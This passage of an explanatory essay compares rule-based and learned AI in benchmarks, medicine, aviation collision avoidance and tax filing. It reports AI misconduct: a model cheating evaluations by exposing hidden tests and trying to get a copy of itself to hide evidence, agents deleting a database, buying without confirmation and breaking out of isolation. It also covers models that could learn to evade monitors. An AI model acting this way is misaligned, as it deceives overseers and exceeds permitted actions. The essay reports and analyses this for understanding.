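Flaws in scoring also affect the tests people use to predict a model's performance. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports a 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate comes from over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

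In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

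The largest estimate is 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same set of runs. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle how to count a program that passes the tests by reading them. Such a program is a failure for someone who needs working software, but finding the hidden tests may be evidence of ability for someone worried about what an agent could do if it ignored its instructions.

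METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It also noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A failure rate measured in one harness may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and task. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

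### Can anyone inspect the reasons?

The first of Lenat and Marcus's 16 requirements for trustworthy AI is that it can explain its reasoning. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more and more basic answers, ending in first principles or accepted facts. As a contrast, they described a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of a claim. ChatGPT cited an article that didn't exist, attributing it to real researchers and a real journal.

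Recording the rules behind each answer is also useful after something goes wrong. Lenat and Marcus stress that almost every rule has exceptions. Even the rule that each person has an older biological mother must have an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. A trustworthy system therefore has to revise its conclusions when it gets new information, and sometimes tell people that it is withdrawing an earlier answer. If the customs program has recorded which rule it used for each parcel, the company can find every form that depended on an outdated rule. A language model that learned the old regulation in training doesn't record which forms depended on it.

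They also complained that language models are unstable, citing a study in which models' answers about whether a number was prime changed from one month to the next. Rule bases change too, as XCON's did every working day, but engineers can compare two versions of a rule line by line. They can learn very little about how a model's answers will change by comparing two sets of weights.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts most of this diagnosis but not the proposal to pair language models with Cyc. It describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and suggests that other researchers may have shown little interest because it is closed. That is a serious objection to a proposal about trust, since outsiders can't inspect rules that only their owner can read. The paper proposes a different form of explicit reasoning, which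 works back from a goal using common-sense knowledge.

Length is another difficulty. A person can check any line of a million-line formal proof and still not understand why the theorem is true. Similarly, a chess program can print the variations that led to a move, but if a neural network scored the final positions, the variations don't explain those scores, which depend on the network's weights.

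A language model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, although it seems to be an easier form of explanation because it is in ordinary words. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39 percent of the time.

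The experiment works because the researchers added the real cause themselves, so they knew what it was. Nobody knows the real cause for an ordinary question, so there is no simple way to measure how complete an explanation is. In the filler experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, repeating "Let me think." improved Gemini's recall of facts. This suggests that explanations are also incomplete because some of the useful calculation leaves no trace in the words.

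A model's written reasoning can be good evidence of misconduct even if it is incomplete. If a model writes that it will look for the hidden tests, a monitor can stop the model. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning and approved of OpenAI's decision not to train Sol on how that reasoning looked. Punishing a model for writing down a plan to cheat could teach it to cheat without writing the plan down.

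METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so easy to see. OpenAI had shared incidents from its own use of the model, including Sol's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR thought a company able to catch these would probably also notice something worse. It might worry more, it said, about a future model that showed far less misconduct, because such a model could have learned to avoid detection. Written reasoning that shows misconduct is therefore much stronger evidence about a model's behaviour than written reasoning that shows none.

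### Which actions are ruled out?

A user may not need to know a system's reasons if the system can do only a few harmless things. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The program can output only legal moves, however much it searches.

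Agents with access to the internet and a command line have far fewer limits of this kind. People often try to add limits through written instructions, but forbidding an action only makes it less likely. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database after its user had forbidden this, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the required confirmation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that should have kept them isolated.

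Newer models follow instructions better. In the customer-service tasks, the most recent ones broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model judged the violations, so the exact rates are uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

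Encoded knowledge has its clearest advantage when a separate program enforces it. A classical planner can't return a plan that its domain model forbids, and an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete records from it. These limits work equally well on weak and strong models, and an engineer can test them without understanding the model.

However, the limit covers only the cases its author wrote down, and a capable search may find one the author left out. Suppose a bank's software refuses any request from an agent to transfer more than $500. The agent can still move $4,990 in ten transfers of $499, so the software also has to limit the total.

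## How do high-stakes fields combine rules and search?

A bank can add a missing transfer limit after losing some money, but hospitals, airlines and taxpayers have less room to learn from mistakes. Medicine, aviation and tax have used encoded knowledge for decades, and neural networks are now an alternative for part of the work. The three fields differ in what knowledge people encode, what the machine searches for or learns, and how people can check the result.

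### MYCIN's prescriptions

MYCIN's rules encoded the knowledge of infectious disease specialists, and its search only had to find which rules applied to the patient. Testing the system was harder, because good doctors often disagree about treatment and no program could check its answers.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blind comparison between MYCIN and human prescribers. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all hundred prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them.

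| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to a majority | Cases where a treatable microbe was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Ten cases are enough to show that it performed at the specialists' level, but not that it was better. It also prescribed sparingly. The patients' own doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, though one drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

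The evaluators disagreed so much that no prescriber could have scored close to 100 percent. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable. MYCIN's score of 65 percent therefore measures agreement with experts, and some of its "errors" were choices that half of them would have made.

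Yet doctors never used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes this to mundane problems that had little to do with the quality of MYCIN's advice. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. A consultation could take half an hour or more when the machine was busy. Most doctors were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics.

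MYCIN's reasoning method made this worse. The program worked backwards from possible conclusions, which determined what it asked and when, so a doctor who had noticed something important had to wait for the program to ask about it. The team had chosen this method partly so that the program would not have to interpret free text.

MYCIN's rules also became outdated quickly. The 1979 evaluation listed up-to-date knowledge among the program's strengths, but the team had stopped developing it in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections.

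The same group did get a later program, ONCOCIN, into a clinic, probably more because they chose a better task than because the program reasoned better. From May 1981, doctors at Stanford used it to manage chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. The plans already existed as written documents, so much of the knowledge was ready to encode. Entering the data took five to seven minutes and replaced a form the doctors would have filled in anyway. They could enter facts in any order and change the program's recommendation.

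### Exam questions, real questions and patients

Language models removed one of MYCIN's obstacles, since a doctor can now describe a patient in ordinary words. Developers have specialised these models for medicine by training them on medical text or connecting them to a library of medical literature.

The first way has given disappointing results. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested models on text from real clinical practice, and most of the medical models did worse than comparable general ones. The paper suggests this is because developers had built many of the medical models on older general models and had trained them mainly on journal articles instead of patient records. Some medium-sized medical models did show promise, and larger models consistently beat smaller ones.

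How well tools that consult a library perform depends on the test. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues reported in 2025 that general-purpose models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. A published reply, listed in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), argues that limited benchmarks restrict how far that conclusion applies.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used questions clinicians had asked in practice, and OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, ranked first in the experts' ratings. The study gives each system a "worth" on a scale where OpenEvidence is 1.00. In the underlying model, a system with a worth of 0.40 would beat OpenEvidence in 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent, of comparisons without a tie.

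Both findings can be right. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one correct answer, and a general model may already have stored the knowledge it needs. A question from a hospital ward may depend on a guideline issued last month, which gives retrieval an advantage. However, experts who approve an answer have not observed what happened to a patient.

Results are weaker in studies that include people. In a randomised study led by researchers at Oxford, about 1,300 members of the public decided what might be wrong in a described medical case and what to do about it. Models from 2024 working alone named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than people who did not use them. Some left out important details, and some overlooked the right suggestion. A high exam score would not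 have predicted this failure, though newer models may ask better questions.

The most encouraging evidence comes from almost 40,000 patient visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A language model read the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of likely mistakes. OpenAI and Penda reported in 2025 that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the records. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly, so the effect on health remains uncertain. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so the result needs independent confirmation.

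### A collision-avoidance table computed in advance

Aviation has the advantage that everyone agrees on what counts as failure. The ACAS X family of systems warns of possible mid-air collisions and advises how to avoid them. Its predecessor, TCAS, used hand-written rules to choose its advice. For ACAS X, developers instead specified how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer worked out the advice.

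*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the action taken and chance. The computation runs on the ground, long before any flight:

1. Divide the possible encounters into a grid of states. In the version for drones, ACAS Xu, a state includes the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous advice.
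2. For each state *s* and each piece of advice *a*, estimate the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of every possible next state *s*′.
3. Assign costs. A near-collision costs a great deal, and disturbing the pilot with advice costs a little.
4. Work backwards from the end of the encounter, using *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′). The score of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the best advice from then on.
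5. Store the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up its situation and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an instruction to turn carries a penalty of 1. If flying straight has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision, its expected penalty is 10. If turning cuts the chance to one in 10,000, its expected penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, so the system tells the aircraft to turn. If the intruder is farther away, the chance of a collision when flying straight might be only one in 100,000. The expected penalty is then 0.1, and the system gives no instruction. The penalties determine how many false alarms the designers will accept to prevent one collision.

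This is the method behind the rook-ending table, with probabilities added.

A fixed table suits certification, in which an authority must approve a system before anyone flies with it. The same reading always produces the same advice, in a known time and with a known amount of memory. Engineers can test the table in millions of simulated encounters, then install that same table in aircraft. But the quality of the advice depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate the table. If real pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes, some of the advice can be wrong even if every entry was calculated correctly.

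### From a table to a neural network

The ACAS Xu table is too large for existing aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes neural networks that were trained to imitate the table's scores and did as well as the table in simulation. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) reports that 45 small networks replaced the two-gigabyte table and take up 2.4 megabytes in total, about 800 times less. Each network covers one part of the table, which keeps the network small enough to run as quickly as a lookup.

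Compressing the table into a neural network replaced exact stored answers with learned approximations. The network also gives answers between the table's grid points, where there are no stored entries to check them against. Good average performance in simulation therefore no longer rules out dangerous advice in a small region.

Researchers responded by trying to prove properties of the networks. Most early proofs covered a single decision, showing, for example, that a network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away. But each piece of advice changes the aircraft's position and therefore what the network advises next, so a series of decisions that each look reasonable could still end in a collision.

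Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole control loop. Their method starts from collisions and works backwards to find which earlier situations could lead to them. If it reaches a situation where the aircraft were still safely apart, it has found an encounter in which the system fails to prevent a collision. The network failed this check even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice at once and an intruder that flies straight.

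Those assumptions strengthen the result, because they rule out bad sensors and slow responses as explanations. The result applies to networks made from an early prototype, not to every compressed table. In the 2019 study, the backward method's counterpart, which follows encounters forwards, verified the safety of two simplified systems that imitate ACAS X.

Rounding can make such proofs much easier. If the system rounds each sensor reading to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network, the network can receive only a limited number of inputs. A computer can then run the network on every possible input and record the answers, so the network is in effect a compressed table again.

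In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) avoid the approximation. A binary decision diagram stores a table as a chart of yes-or-no questions about the input. Where two branches lead to identical sets of answers, the chart keeps one copy, which saves space without changing any entry. To check that the system never advises a turn towards a close intruder, a program combines this chart with another that describes the forbidden situations. If no input satisfies both, the rule holds. Otherwise, the program produces a specific input that breaks it.

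A third option keeps the network but limits where the system may use it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design that divides all possible situations into boxes with edges at the table's grid values. For each box, a verification program checks whether everything the network might advise agrees with the table. The system can then use the network where the two agree and the stored table elsewhere. In an earlier study of horizontal turns, the network used more memory than the remaining table, so the designers kept most of the benefit of compression.

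### Can language models complete a tax return?

Tax law changes every year and can't be derived from physics, but it consists largely of written rules that give a definite result. Companies encode these rules in a tax engine, a conventional program that turns a taxpayer's information into a completed return. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a dozen companies have ever built one for the United States. Federal and state income tax rules run to more than 75,000 pages, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has no engine of its own against which to check answers.

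Bock and colleagues at the tax software company Column Tax gave models all the information needed to complete 51 fairly simple federal returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81 percent of the important lines right but only 32 percent of the returns, because a mistake on one line carries over to others. A larger thinking budget helped it only up to a point. Column Tax's own engine scores 100 percent by definition, because the company used it to verify the expected answers.

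A model can reason correctly about tax rates and still get the tax wrong. In one example of a common error, Claude Opus 4 calculated that a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000 owes $2,789, which is 10 percent of the first $16,550 plus 12 percent of the rest. But the IRS requires taxpayers with incomes below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792 for heads of household with incomes between $26,000 and $26,050. The table evidently uses the middle of that range, $26,025. A program that contains the table always returns the right figure, which a model can't work out from the tax rates alone.

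In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a poverty line of $15,060 instead of the correct $14,580. The larger number is the official figure for 2024, the year of the return, but the 2024 form uses the 2023 figure. Retrieval could supply this rule if the model searched for it.

Models have improved since then. *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, has 55 returns for the tax year 2025 and is harder in one way, because the model has to ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 filled in every important field correctly on 64 percent of the returns, the highest share of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final result right on 82 percent. Access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points. The two benchmarks use different returns and scoring, so their figures don't measure progress exactly.

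The correct answers in TaxLab come from 3,142 executable rules, and a certified accountant checked every one. Each rule fills one field on a form, cites an official source and lists the other fields it depends on, so the researchers can trace a model's mistake to a particular rule. Opus 5.5's errors were concentrated in a few areas, and its error rate on medical and dental deductions was 5.2 times its average. A firm could use this to decide which returns an accountant should check.

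Rules need more work after they are first encoded. *Law And Order* (2026) reports that the solver code in OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, grew from 14,114 lines for 2024 to 16,060 for 2025. Three new forms account for 1,478 of the extra lines. The paper tests whether language models can do this work by translating tax law into formal rules.

Questions without a single correct number are harder to test. Vals AI's *tax agent bench* contains 193 research questions, and another language model grades the answers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.6 percent at about $13 a question, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.1 percent at about $5. The higher score costs more than twice as much, and because a language model did the grading, it isn't certain that a client would notice the difference.

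### Translating the case and solving the statute

In some systems, a language model turns a taxpayer's description of their situation into formal facts, and a solver, a program that applies formal rules exactly, calculates the tax.

Most experiments with this design use a test set called SARA, which contains nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) explains that people translated both the law and the cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, so that one query answers each case correctly. Like MYCIN, Prolog starts from the question and works back to the facts.

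Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tried three arrangements on the 100 cases that ask for a tax amount. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated both the law and the case. In the third, it used the hand-written version of the law and translated only the case, with five similar cases as examples. If a program failed to run, the system sent the case to a human expert. The table gives right answers, wrong answers and referrals:

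| Model | Direct answer | Translates law and case | Translates case only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

The hand-encoded law helped every model in the table. It helped GPT-4.1 most, even though that model doesn't reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1 also beat o3, a reasoning model that costs the same per token. The difference was larger between DeepSeek's models, where the ordinary model got 78 cases right and the reasoning model got 40. Once people have encoded the law, the model has to copy the style of the examples, and long reasoning seems to make it worse at this.

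The translation of the facts remains the weak point. Only five of GPT-5's fourteen failures stopped the program and reached an expert. The other nine were wrong answers, which must have come from the translation because the law and the solver were both exact. For example, the rules might look for a marriage with a date, but the model instead writes that Alice is Bob's spouse. Prolog treats anything it can't prove as false, so it may calculate Alice's tax as if she were single. The program runs without an error, and every step of its reasoning is valid.

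Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, show which cases cause trouble. They also changed the numbers in the law and in the cases, so that a model couldn't rely on answers it had seen in training. Here are the average scores of twelve models, in percent. In the last row, the changed version only rewords the cases:

| Type of question | Direct: original → changed | Solver: original → changed |
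|---|---|---|
| How much tax is due? | 58 → 50 | 83 → 80 |
| Yes or no, with arithmetic | 93 → 78 | 94 → 92 |
| Yes or no, concepts only | 89 → 88 | 79 → 79 |

The solver was better whenever the answer depended on arithmetic, and it handled changed rules much better. But on questions such as whether someone counts as a dependent, direct answers were more accurate by about ten percentage points. These questions depend on what the words in the story mean, and translating the story into a fixed vocabulary can lose some of that meaning.

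The solver's advantage on tax amounts is also smaller for strong models. It raised GPT-4o's score from 10 to 82 percent, but GPT-5.1's only from 82 to 83 percent. But when Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed both the law and the cases, GPT-5.1 scored 66 percent without the solver and 77 percent with it.

Memorisation probably explains part of the drop in direct answers. Gemini 3 Pro picked the original wording of a SARA question from several paraphrases about 90 percent of the time after adjusting for chance, which suggests that the test was in its training data. The changed yes-or-no questions may also have been harder, because the amounts in their false statements were only 1 to 5 percent off. The researchers used the Prolog rules to calculate the new answers, so any mistake in those rules would favour the solver.

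SARA also leaves out the hardest part of legal work because it removes ambiguities from the statutes. Real statutes contain words such as "reasonable" that courts interpret case by case, and someone has to decide what such a word means before a solver can start.

### Where the combined designs fail

ACAS X searches in advance and stores the result in a fixed table. This works because a few numbers can describe an encounter between two aircraft, though a table built for one intruder does not cover a second. With ten grid values for each of seven inputs, a table needs ten million states, and each further input makes it ten times larger. A patient's record may contain hundreds of relevant measurements, so no hospital can calculate the best treatment for every possible patient beforehand.

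When a model proposes actions and rules can veto them, nobody has to write a complete table. The safety-net design applies its rules before take-off, and a hospital could apply them during treatment by checking a model's prescription against the patient's allergies. Like the bank's transfer limit, such rules cover only what someone thought to write down, and they also need an accurate record. If a model leaves out an allergy when it summarises the record, the rule can miss a prescription it should block, just as the tax solver can give a wrong answer when a marriage is mistranslated. Strict rules can raise too many warnings. Doctors already override many automatic drug warnings because so many are irrelevant, and they may then ignore the one that matters.

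The last resort is to hand doubtful cases to a person. In their tax experiments, Jurayj and colleagues charged $270 for each referral, the average cost of filing a return in the United States. They also charged the full amount of any overpayment and a 20 percent penalty on large underpayments. GPT-4.1 with the hand-written law cost $248 a case, mostly because of a few very expensive mistakes. When the system accepted an answer only if two separate attempts agreed, referrals rose from 5 to 14 and the cost fell to $40 a case.

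The same check raised GPT-5's cost from $15.78 a case with one attempt to $29.28 with two. The $13.50 difference is exactly the price of five more referrals per hundred cases, so the three errors that the check removed must have carried no penalty. This can happen partly because the cost formula charges nothing for underpaying by less than $5,000, so a system tuned to it would learn to understate people's tax.

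None of these figures includes the work of translating the law by hand. They also depend on the system recognising its doubtful cases, which it can fail to do when two attempts agree on the same mistake. The most cautious combination for GPT-4.1, which required a direct answer and a solver answer to agree, made no errors but answered only 47 of the 100 cases. A system with a true error rate of 6 percent would get all 47 right about one time in twenty.

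People are an imperfect safeguard too. The more reliable a system is, the fewer errors its reviewer sees, and the easier it becomes to approve everything. In the Oxford study, people often failed to use good advice they were given. One possible remedy, as in ONCOCIN, is to build the review into a task the expert has to do anyway.

### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act leaves the choice between rules and search to developers. If it classes a system as high-risk, they must manage risks, use suitable data, document the design, record events automatically, allow human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The people who oversee the system must be aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. On predictability, the Act requires a known failure rate and a usable record, but not identical answers to identical questions.

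These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, which include emergency triage of patients and tools that help judges interpret the law. A program that helps people file tax returns isn't on the list. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The Act as passed in 2024 put medical devices that need outside assessment in this second group. It leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law.

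In the United States, medical software can avoid regulation as a device if it meets several conditions, including that a doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice. A language model can cite its sources, but the doctor then has to read them because the model's written reasoning may be incomplete.

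Aviation regulators have had to adapt a process designed for ordinary software. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test that code. They can't do this with a neural network, since no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks for "learning assurance". An applicant must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data covers them, and provide evidence that the network performs well on data it was not trained on. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, and excludes those that keep learning in service.

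In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguished "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" ones, which change as they operate. A network with fixed weights, like the ACAS X table, does not change during operation. An industry standard, AS6983, is meant to set out the evidence in detail, but it was still forthcoming in August 2026. The researchers who designed the safety net have already matched their proofs and measurements to the standard's objectives.

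US tax law regulates the result instead of the method, so a taxpayer can face the 20 percent penalty for a large underpayment no matter who or what prepared the return. Jurayj and colleagues point out that the same penalty applies to negligence, and that one could read the law to mean that letting an AI system do one's taxes is negligent. Their cost estimates assume that using an AI system is not negligent.
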